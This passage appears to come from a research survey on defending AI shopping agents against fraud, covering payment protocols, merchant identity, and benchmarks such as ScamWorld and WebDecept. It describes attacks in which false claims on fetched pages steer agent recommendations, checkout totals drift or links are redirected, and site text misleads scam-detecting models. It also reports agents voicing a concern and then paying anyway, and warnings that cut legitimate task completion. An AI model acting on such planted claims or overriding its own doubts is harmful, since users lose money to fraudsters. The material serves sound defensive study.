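Signed offers come too late to stop a false claim from influencing which product the agent chooses. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Mandate* that AP2 mainly protects the signed documents and does not cover the catalogue data and tool results that shape them. They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk, including false or malicious content that reaches the agent before anyone signs.

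Louck and colleagues measured how often one such attack works. The agent sees two products that fit the user's request, and the merchant's text claims that the cheaper one has been discontinued and that the more expensive one is its successor. The text contains no instruction. A small Gemini model, from the line that AP2's sample software uses, recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. Across 17 Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. It was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which tended to treat the claim as something to verify with the merchant.

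They also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the most effective sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed the claim in all 12 trials when it fetched a web page containing the same sentence. Without the sentence, the page never changed the recommendation.

Comparing the cart with the listing didn't stop any of 68 successful attacks of this kind, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues therefore add a rule that requires the user's confirmation if the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest match. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also flagged all 16 legitimate premium purchases where the user had set no budget, but none of the eight where the user had set one.

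Under the rule Louck and colleagues describe, a stated budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount. They argue that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions and leaves the protection intact, but a false claim could still move a buyer with a $60 limit from a $45 pair to a $58 pair without triggering a question.

### What shops publish before payment

Even honest shops often don't publish enough for an agent to work out the total. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 by checking 330 online stores against the same kind of order. The order was for one item, delivered to New York within 10 days and returnable within 14, with a budget of the displayed price plus 25%. Software that identified itself as a bot collected the pages, and fixed rules determined whether each shop's own pages gave enough information to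 tell if the order's terms were met.

With the simpler of two page readers, the rules could determine the full cost at only 18 of the 330 stores. At 178 stores, the pages didn't give enough information to determine it, because of tax in 137 cases and shipping in 41. For the rest, the software couldn't read or find the necessary pages, or the rules were inconclusive. An agent that bought only where the pages established the full cost would therefore reject almost every store.

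The strict rules counted a statement that tax applies only if the page also gave an amount or a rate. Sales tax in New York City is below 9%, so an agent with this information could often have established that the tax would fit within the 25% margin. The software also made mistakes. When an AI model reviewed the stored pages for a sample of verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 57% of the failures. Most of the disagreements arose because the rules had missed terms that the shop did state. The true number of stores with a determinable total is therefore probably higher than 18.

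The researchers examined four large merchants more closely and found that each left at least one condition unsettled. On one page, an airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours, but on another it excluded part of the fare from refunds. A resort stated its nightly rate but not whether tax was extra. But its cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the buyer's requirements, so the agent could reject the offer without knowing the total price.

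A signed checkout would fill many of these gaps, because it must include the total and can list tax separately. But in the assessment, none of the four merchants provided a signed offer before the agent had to commit, as far as the researchers could observe. In their wider check, only 28 of 429 sites published the profile that UCP requires, and 21 of those used the same hosted shopping platform.

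### Proof of identity

Browsers already check one proof of identity, the web certificate. The most common type proves only that whoever runs the server controls the domain name, so the reseller can easily get one for its own domain. It doesn't show who owns the business or whether the business makes headphones.

Some certificates also include a company's legal name, which the issuer checks against official records. But different companies can have the same name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got such a certificate for it, although it had no connection to the payment company Stripe.

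A merchant's signature has the same weakness. Under UCP, merchants publish their signing keys on their own websites, so a valid signature shows that the checkout came from whoever controls the site. If the reseller puts the manufacturer's name on a checkout and signs it with its own key, the signature will still be valid.

The headphone buyer needs a link between the brand and a particular web address or payment account, and someone other than the shop has to provide it. Several parties could do so:

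- The manufacturer can publish a list of its own shops and authorised dealers. The user or the agent still has to find the manufacturer's real website, for example from the packaging of an earlier purchase.
- A payment processor can report the registered business behind a merchant account. This would reveal that an unrelated company is receiving the money, but not whether that company is an authorised dealer.
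- A trademark register can name the brand's legal owner, though usually not its web address or payment account.

An entry in a registry proves only that the registry's operator accepted it, so the entry's value depends on how carefully the operator checks applicants and protects the list. Aviv and colleagues list the registries that agents use to find merchants as one part of AP2 that attackers could target, since a false entry could send an agent to an impostor.

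AP2 can enforce payment to the correct payee once that payee is known. Louck and colleagues applied a list of allowed payees to 634 attacks that had redirected a payment to someone else's account, and this check blocked all of them. It would have allowed a payment to the reseller if someone had put the reseller on the list.

A marketplace makes a seller's identity harder to establish. Aviv and colleagues point out that an agent may deal with a single marketplace identity while a hidden seller supplies the item and sets the price. The user can then have proof that the marketplace is genuine and still not know who is selling the headphones.

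Some current work on identity helps merchants recognise legitimate agents. One example is Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) groups with AP2, x402 and MPP. The headphone buyer has the opposite problem and needs protection from an impostor shop.

The merchant benchmark also shows that a shop's own statement proves little. Under the benchmark's rules, the check for a seller's name could pass or remain undecided, but it could not fail. A shop that displayed another seller's name would presumably have passed.

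### Evidence about the goods

To know whether a particular pair of headphones is new, someone other than the seller has to examine the pair or know its history. Most of the evidence a purchase produces concerns something else. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues set out what each kind can support:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The agent's own record | That the agent reports having seen the terms |
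| A checkout signed by the merchant | That the merchant committed to the terms |
| A page capture by an independent witness | That the merchant displayed the terms at a certain time |
| The payment processor's record | The amount, the time and the business that took the payment |
| A delivery company's scan | That a delivery took place and when |

The table doesn't show whether the headphones are new. The paper describes the value of a merchant's signature as "non-repudiation, not truth", meaning the merchant can't later deny having made the commitment.

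The manufacturer may know more about the individual item. Some manufacturers let buyers look up a serial number and see when the warranty began, which may reveal that a product is used. But a dishonest seller can copy the serial number from a new pair and send a different one.

An independent inspector can examine the item itself. eBay offers this for some watches, handbags and trainers, which go to an authenticator before they reach the buyer. If the inspector sends the item directly to the buyer, the seller cannot swap it. A signed certificate is weaker evidence, because it proves what the inspector stated about one item but not that the seller will send that item. The cost of inspection would also be hard to justify for a $49 pair of headphones.

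Clark and Wilson's purchasing example suggests a simpler remedy: withhold payment until the goods arrive. If a payment service holds the money for a few days, the buyer can inspect the goods and object. But skilfully refurbished headphones may look new, and a dishonest buyer can complain about good ones, so someone still has to settle disputes.

Without inspection or delayed payment, the buyer has to rely on the seller's reputation, return policies, card refunds and consumer law. A signed checkout can help with these if it includes the word "new". UCP's format has a title for each item and an optional field for return terms, and the merchant's signature covers both. The reseller could still sign a false description, but the user could later prove what the reseller had promised.

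### Agreement among several sources

Other facts are easier to check because many people know them. An agent can look up a product's usual price, whether the manufacturer has discontinued it, and the manufacturer's web address. A second source could have exposed the false claim about a discontinued product in Louck and colleagues' tests.

Suppose the agent collects five quotes for the headphones, and up to two of them may be false. The three honest ones are $57, $58 and $60. The attacker can choose the other two freely:

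| False quotes | All five in order | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49 and $49 | 49, 49, 57, 58, 60 | $57 | $54.60 |
| $49 and $500 | 49, 57, 58, 60, 500 | $58 | $144.80 |
| $500 and $500 | 57, 58, 60, 500, 500 | $60 | $235.00 |

The mean can end up almost anywhere, but the median always stays between the lowest and the highest honest quote. If it were above $60, the middle quote and the two after it would all have to be false, which would make three false quotes. The same argument rules out a median below $57. More generally, the median of $n$ quotes stays within the honest range if at most $f$ are false and

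$$n \geq 2f + 1.$$

The agent can't use the median to predict what the reseller will charge, because each shop sets its own price. But $49 is unusually cheap for a new pair compared with the median, so the agent has a reason to ask whether the headphones are refurbished, although an honest sale would look just as suspicious.

Answers in text need a different method. Many systems give a language model several web passages at once, so one malicious passage can affect how the model treats the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer the question separately from each passage, then combines the answers with a fixed procedure. For free text, one version counts how often each keyword appears across the answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from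 them.

The guarantee is easiest to see for a question with fixed options. Suppose that, without an attack, $a$ passages support the right answer and $b$ support the most popular wrong one. An attacker who replaces at most $k$ passages can take $k$ votes from the right answer and give them to the wrong one. The right answer still wins if

$$a - k > b + k.$$

With seven votes for the right address and two for a wrong one, the right address still wins by five votes to four if the attacker replaces two of the correct passages. If the attacker replaces three, the wrong address wins by five to four. RobustRAG can therefore guarantee a correct answer only for some questions, up to a stated number of malicious passages, and only if there are enough correct passages to begin with.

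A later system, ReliabilityRAG (2025), looks for a large group of retrieved documents that don't contradict one another and gives priority to the more reliable ones. This can help if a few obscure pages contradict established sources, but somebody has to decide which sources are reliable.

All these methods count sources, and the count is misleading if the sources aren't independent. Price-comparison sites often take their figures from the shops themselves. If the reseller sends $49 to five such sites, the agent finds five matching quotes and a median of $49, but all five quotes come from the reseller.

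An attacker can also create sources. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted authority to verify identities, one participant can generally pose as many. A seller who fills most of the search results with its own review sites can outvote the honest ones, whether the agent uses a median or a majority. The agent could prevent this by counting only sources on an independently maintained list, but it would then depend on whoever maintains the list.

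Honest sources may also be hard to reach. In a separate check of home pages on 30 September 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that 29.2% of the retail sites were unreadable to both of their openly declared bots. Dishonest shops have an incentive to let agents in, so they may be overrepresented in the quotes an agent collects.

Even reliable, independent sources can't be used to check every claim. They may agree on the model's usual price and the manufacturer's web address, but they contain no information about the particular pair of headphones in the reseller's warehouse.

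## Which recorded scams these designs would stop

Recorded fraud is more varied than the three convenient lies in the invented headphone shop example, and researchers have turned some of it into tests for agents. ScamWorld contains rebuilt copies of reported scam websites, WebDecept alters the pages of a test shop while an agent is buying something, and E-Commerce Bench includes suppliers who may cheat after the deal. There appears to be no published test of a dual-LLM or label-tracking agent on any of them. The results therefore show how ordinary agents cope, and any claim about what the structural designs would add is an inference.

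### Rebuilt scam websites

Wu and colleagues started from 88,009 web addresses reported as scams and rebuilt 363 of the sites, which cover 38 fraud mechanisms and 26 languages. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or buying an online course. It counts as deceived if it takes the final step, such as paying or entering a password, regardless of what it tells the user afterwards. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same models to look around each site and judge whether it was a scam.

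| Model | Deceived during a task | Recognised the scam when asked | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

The models completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the less gullible ones weren't just refusing to act. When asked directly, they recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them. Because the two tests used different instructions, this doesn't prove they had noticed the fraud during the task. But in 220 of the 492 deceived runs, the agent mentioned a specific risk and still went ahead. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner and then sent it, although the site stated that the deposit wouldn't count towards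 the rent. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request to justify it, and some treated the user's spending limit as approval of unexpected fees.

The agents went through with 28% of the scams that required a payment but only 2% of those that required passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Some of the structural designs' strongest guarantees are against leaks, which the agents already avoid fairly well. Dongol's theorems, for example, cover private data but not purchases.

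Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to the user's request, "Note: some websites may be scams; check before you ...", and reran three of the models. Deception fell by 24 percentage points overall, and from 34% to 2% on tasks that involved a payment. The models still completed 154 of 159 tasks on legitimate sites. Telling the models that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

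The deception and recognition rates come from favourable conditions. Each agent starts on the scam site, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would reach one. Every site shows a sign of the fraud before the final step, and the researchers had to add that sign to about half of the sites. Some fake trust signals appear only on the scam sites, which may make those sites easier to recognise.

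Results also varied widely between sites. Of the 363 scam sites, 186 deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. The hardest scams to recognize looked like ordinary businesses and asked for an ordinary payment, as the headphone reseller does.

### Changed totals, carts and links

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, the paper that introduced WebDecept, uses software to alter the pages of a harmless shop during 45 shopping tasks. Three of its seven manipulations resemble the false price. One, called price drift, raises the checkout total by 20%. Another adds a donation to the cart that nobody requested. The third changes the link behind the agent's next click, a change visible in the accessibility tree but not in a screenshot.

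With only a general warning that websites may be untrustworthy, all five models failed every time they reached one of these manipulations. The researchers then gave them explicit rules. The agent had to check that the cart contained only what the user had requested and that the total equalled the items plus shipping and tax, minus discounts. It also had to avoid clicks that might leave the site. The failure rates under these rules were:

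| Model | Price drift | Added donation | Redirected link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 14% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 27% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 83% | 26% | 100% |

The rules worked fairly well for the donation but poorly for the total, although checking a total takes only simple arithmetic. GPT-5.1 detected price drift more often when the total was 1.5 or 2 times the correct amount, while ordinary code can also detect small discrepancies. This is good evidence for having code do such checks instead of the model.

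These models are about a year old, but newer ones still have the problem. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, ran the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that ScamWorld's sites deceived least often. They compared seven defences, including their own, called Veer. None of the seven is a dual-LLM or label-tracking design, but three of them are informative here:

| Defence | Price drift | Added donation | Redirected link | Tasks completed safely |
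|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 82% | 87% | 28.6% |
| Spotlighting: marks page text as untrusted for the model | 80% | 78% | 82% | 27.3% |
| Guardrail: a model assesses the page and warns the agent | 2% | 29% | 49% | 29.5% |
| Veer | 0% | 0% | 2% | 41.0% |

The last column covers all seven manipulations. No method could score 100%, because the benchmark defines no safe way to finish a purchase after price drift or a redirected link.

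Spotlighting labels text as untrusted for the model, but no code blocks actions because of the label. Its poor result therefore isn't evidence against FIDES, which enforces its labels in code.

Veer is closer to the structural designs. It lists what the user authorised in the original request, and nothing on a web page can add to that list. Before each action, it predicts the consequences and compares them with the list. However, the prediction comes from a model that reads the page, so the page might mislead it in ways that couldn't affect ordinary code comparing two numbers.

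Veer also repairs problems where it can, for example by removing an unwanted donation from the cart and letting the agent continue. On another benchmark, Yang and colleagues tested a version that only blocked harmful actions, and the share of completed tasks fell from 86.4% to 51.1%. COBRA's proxies and the label policies can only block, so they would also reduce task completion unless the planner had written a branch for removing unwanted items.

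### Suppliers who cheat after the deal

Some scams show no sign before payment. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year and bargained with 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Some fraudulent suppliers overcharged, with a lowest price up to about 1.5 times what an honest supplier would accept. Others quoted honest prices but then sent only 60% to 70% of the goods, or sent defective stock, at least 40% of which customers returned.

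The share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money but still sent 18.48% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers. Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money sent to fraudulent suppliers, and short deliveries for the next largest part. Most of the money therefore went to sellers whose prices didn't reveal the fraud. A price limit wouldn't have blocked these orders, and an identity check would have confirmed that the supplier was the intended one.

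The bargaining still offered a faint clue, because fraudulent suppliers lower their prices more slowly than honest ones. An agent notices this only if it bargains for several rounds. A planner that receives only the final price would miss it, unless its plan recorded and compared every offer.

A business that buys repeatedly can also learn from deliveries. Ordinary code could compare the quantity received with the quantity paid for and stop ordering from a supplier that sends too little. Defective goods are harder to trace because the simulation pools stock from different suppliers before customers return anything. The headphone buyer places only one order, so neither method would help in time.

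Whether a demand for payment before delivery is suspicious depends on the payment system. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud against agents that spend money, points out that under x402 the buyer always pays before delivery, so this demand is not a warning sign. Under UCP, the buyer first authorises a payment, and a seller who insists on collecting it before delivery looks suspicious. The paper also notes that identity checks don't help when the authorised party itself causes the loss.

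### Scams and the mechanisms that might stop them

The next table matches six kinds of scam with the mechanisms from earlier sections, based on how the designs work rather than on test results. ScamWorld treats the first two kinds as one mechanism, but a design would need different information to stop each.

| Scam | What could stop it | What it would need to know | What would still get through |
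|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a private account | A limit on payees | The correct account, from the user or another trusted source | A fraudster whom the user has named as the payee |
| Off-site payment | A limit on web hosts and payment tools | Which payment services the real shop uses | Fraud through the shop's normal checkout |
| Brand impersonation | A limit on web hosts | The brand's real web address | An impostor whose address the user has approved |
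| Price drift | A limit on the amount, or a comparison of the signed cart with the listing | The user's maximum, or the listed price and permitted extras | With only a maximum, any increase that stays below it |
| Fake reviews | Nothing reliable | Whether the reviewers bought and used the product | A purchase based on reviews the seller invented |
| Non-delivery | Nothing before payment, but a payment service could hold the money | Whether the right goods arrived | A loss up to the limit if the seller is paid first |

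Limits on whom an agent can pay and which hosts it can contact address common kinds of fraud. The main warning sign was brand impersonation on 149 of ScamWorld's sites and payment to a private or outside account on 125, making these the two most common families of mechanisms. But ScamWorld's tasks begin on the fraudulent site, so a planner that treats the starting address as the user's choice will add the scammer's site to the list of approved hosts.

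In one investment scam task, the user asks the agent to put $200 into a plan that promises a return of 8,000% after 450 days. A careful planner would allow one payment of $200 to that site, which is what the scammer wants. The limits keep the site from changing the deal, but the deal the user asked for is already fraudulent. Investment fraud had the highest deception rate of any family in ScamWorld, at 34%.

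Fixed limits work much better when the site adds a condition later. On a Russian site in ScamWorld, an agent paid a 200-rouble "activation" fee to release a 100-rouble bonus. If the user asks only to withdraw the bonus, the request doesn't call for any outgoing payment, so the planner can set the limit to zero. The payment will then fail whatever reason the site gives for the fee.

An overall budget is less effective against price drift. WebDecept's 20% increase would raise the price of the $49 headphones to $58.80, so only a comparison with the listing, such as Louck and colleagues' check, would catch it. The same comparison would catch the donation if the shop had never displayed it or the user had never requested it. A limit on hosts would block the redirected link if it led to another domain, but not if it led to a different page on the same site.

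Fake reviews are hard to assess from these experiments. They appeared on 110 of ScamWorld's sites, almost always alongside another fraud that was the main warning sign. When Wu and colleagues removed the fake reviews, seals and team pages, deception rose by 5 percentage points, although the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect. The fakes may have made the sites easier to recognize as scams. Labels on individual page elements wouldn't help on these sites, because the seller writes both the reviews and the product description.

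### The loss of suspicion

Isolation keeps both hidden instructions and signs of fraud from the planner. In ScamWorld, ordinary agents stopped and warned the user in 75% of the runs on scam sites. An isolated agent whose plan contained no test for fraud would pay whenever the limits allowed it, so it could fall for more of these scams than the ordinary agents did.

Much of the lost suspicion is hard to replace with specific tests. In 817 of the 1,700 runs that ended in a warning, the agent stopped before the decisive sign of fraud had appeared, because something else about the site had made it suspicious. A planner would have had to foresee that other sign to test for it. In another run, an agent asked to buy an online course read the fine print, opened the terms it referred to, and found a hidden subscription of $29 a month. A fixed plan would open those terms only if the planner had included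 that step. But agents opened a page with terms, reviews or company details in only 88 of the 1,700 runs.

A design can make an agent less able to spot a scam even if its planner reads the page. INTACT, the system described in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, shows the planning model one page element at a time, so that text in one element can't influence a decision about another. The model therefore can't consider an implausible claim elsewhere on the page when it decides whether to click "Buy". INTACT is designed for sites with honest owners, and its threat model excludes attackers who control the site. Similar exclusions in other papers may explain why nobody has tested these designs on scam shops.

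The case for isolation is that agents often act on claims despite being suspicious of them. In almost half of the ScamWorld runs where the agent was deceived, it also stated a concern. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness using 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules. Five models rated how credible each notice was on a seven-point scale, and the user then asked them to act on it. When a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

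An ordinary agent may notice that an unexpected fee is odd and still decide that the user's request covers it. The isolated planner never sees the seller's explanation, and the code that enforces its fixed limits doesn't interpret it, so neither can be persuaded to make an exception. Isolation therefore gives up a model's ability to notice unfamiliar fraud but makes the user's stated terms much harder to relax. Based on the evidence from ScamWorld, this is a good tradeoff against surprise fees and changed payees, but a poor one against a fraudulent investment that stays within the user's terms.

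### Asking the quarantined model for a verdict

A plan doesn't have to give up suspicion altogether, because the quarantined model reads the page and can give its opinion. The planner could add a question before every purchase:

```
verdict = quarantined_model("Legitimate, scam or unsure?", pages)
if verdict != "legitimate":
    stop_and_warn_user()
# The limits on host, payee and amount still apply.
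```

The recognition rates of 88% to 100% support this idea, as does the result for Guardrail, which nearly eliminated price drift by having a model assess the page first. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) provides a precedent with two models. Its quarantined agent inspects suspicious tool descriptions and tool results before they reach the privileged agent, although it looks for hidden instructions.

Ordinary code would also act on the answer more reliably than the model does. If code had blocked every notice that Kanaan and colleagues' models rated 3 or lower, it would have prevented all the harmful actions that followed those ratings. Asking for a rating had some effect even without such a rule, since the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the researchers left out the question.

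The recognition rates may be lower in a real plan because ScamWorld's agents could explore each site before they answered, whereas a quarantined model has no tools and sees only the pages that the plan has loaded. ScamWorld's agents pointed out fake trust signals on nearly every scam site but identified the fraud mechanism on only a third to a half of them. A user who receives a warning without a clear reason may ignore it.

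False alarms could also be a problem, because most shops are honest. Suppose that one in every 100 sites an agent visits is a scam, and that the model flags 97% of scams and 4% of honest sites, roughly the averages in ScamWorld. In 10,000 visits, it would flag 97 scams and 396 honest sites, so about four out of five warnings would be wrong. The 4% comes from only 53 legitimate sites, so the real rate could be quite different, but even a small error rate matters when fraud is rare. Caution can also reduce legitimate work far more than it did in ScamWorld. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about false notices, its harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its completion of legitimate requests fell from 89% to 48%.

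A more basic objection is that the verdict comes from the page, so the join rule makes it untrusted, like the result of the price check. *CaMeLoT* points out that an injection in CaMeL can only alter a variable's value. But here that value is the verdict on whether the site is a scam, so the attacker only needs to alter it.

Attackers can influence such verdicts in practice. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested language models that detect phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords and other data. They found that text embedded in the site could mislead even leading models. Some of this text contains instructions for the model, but some only makes a false claim, such as that the site is a university's training exercise. Restricting the model to three possible verdicts stops neither kind, because "legitimate" is one of them.

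The objection is much weaker if the verdict can only stop a purchase. A dishonest shop that gets a false "legitimate" is then no better off than if the question hadn't been asked, because the limits on host, payee and amount still apply. The verdict becomes dangerous if it can loosen a restriction, for example by raising the spending limit or allowing a purchase without the user's approval. The shop would then be vouching for itself, as in the earlier plan that endorsed a price based on the page's claim to be the manufacturer's own.

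Attackers can still exploit a verdict that can only stop purchases. A competitor could post a review on an honest shop's site that makes the model output "scam", much as Xiao's false compliance warnings made agents abandon legitimate tasks. The user would lose an order, which is usually less serious than losing money to a fraudster.

The verdict is also more useful if the model receives evidence from outside the page. Koide and colleagues' defence looks up the suspected brand's real web addresses in an independent list and gives them to the model along with the page. Agents may not look for such evidence on their own. Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs. A fixed plan can include the lookup before every purchase, even when the page raises no suspicion.
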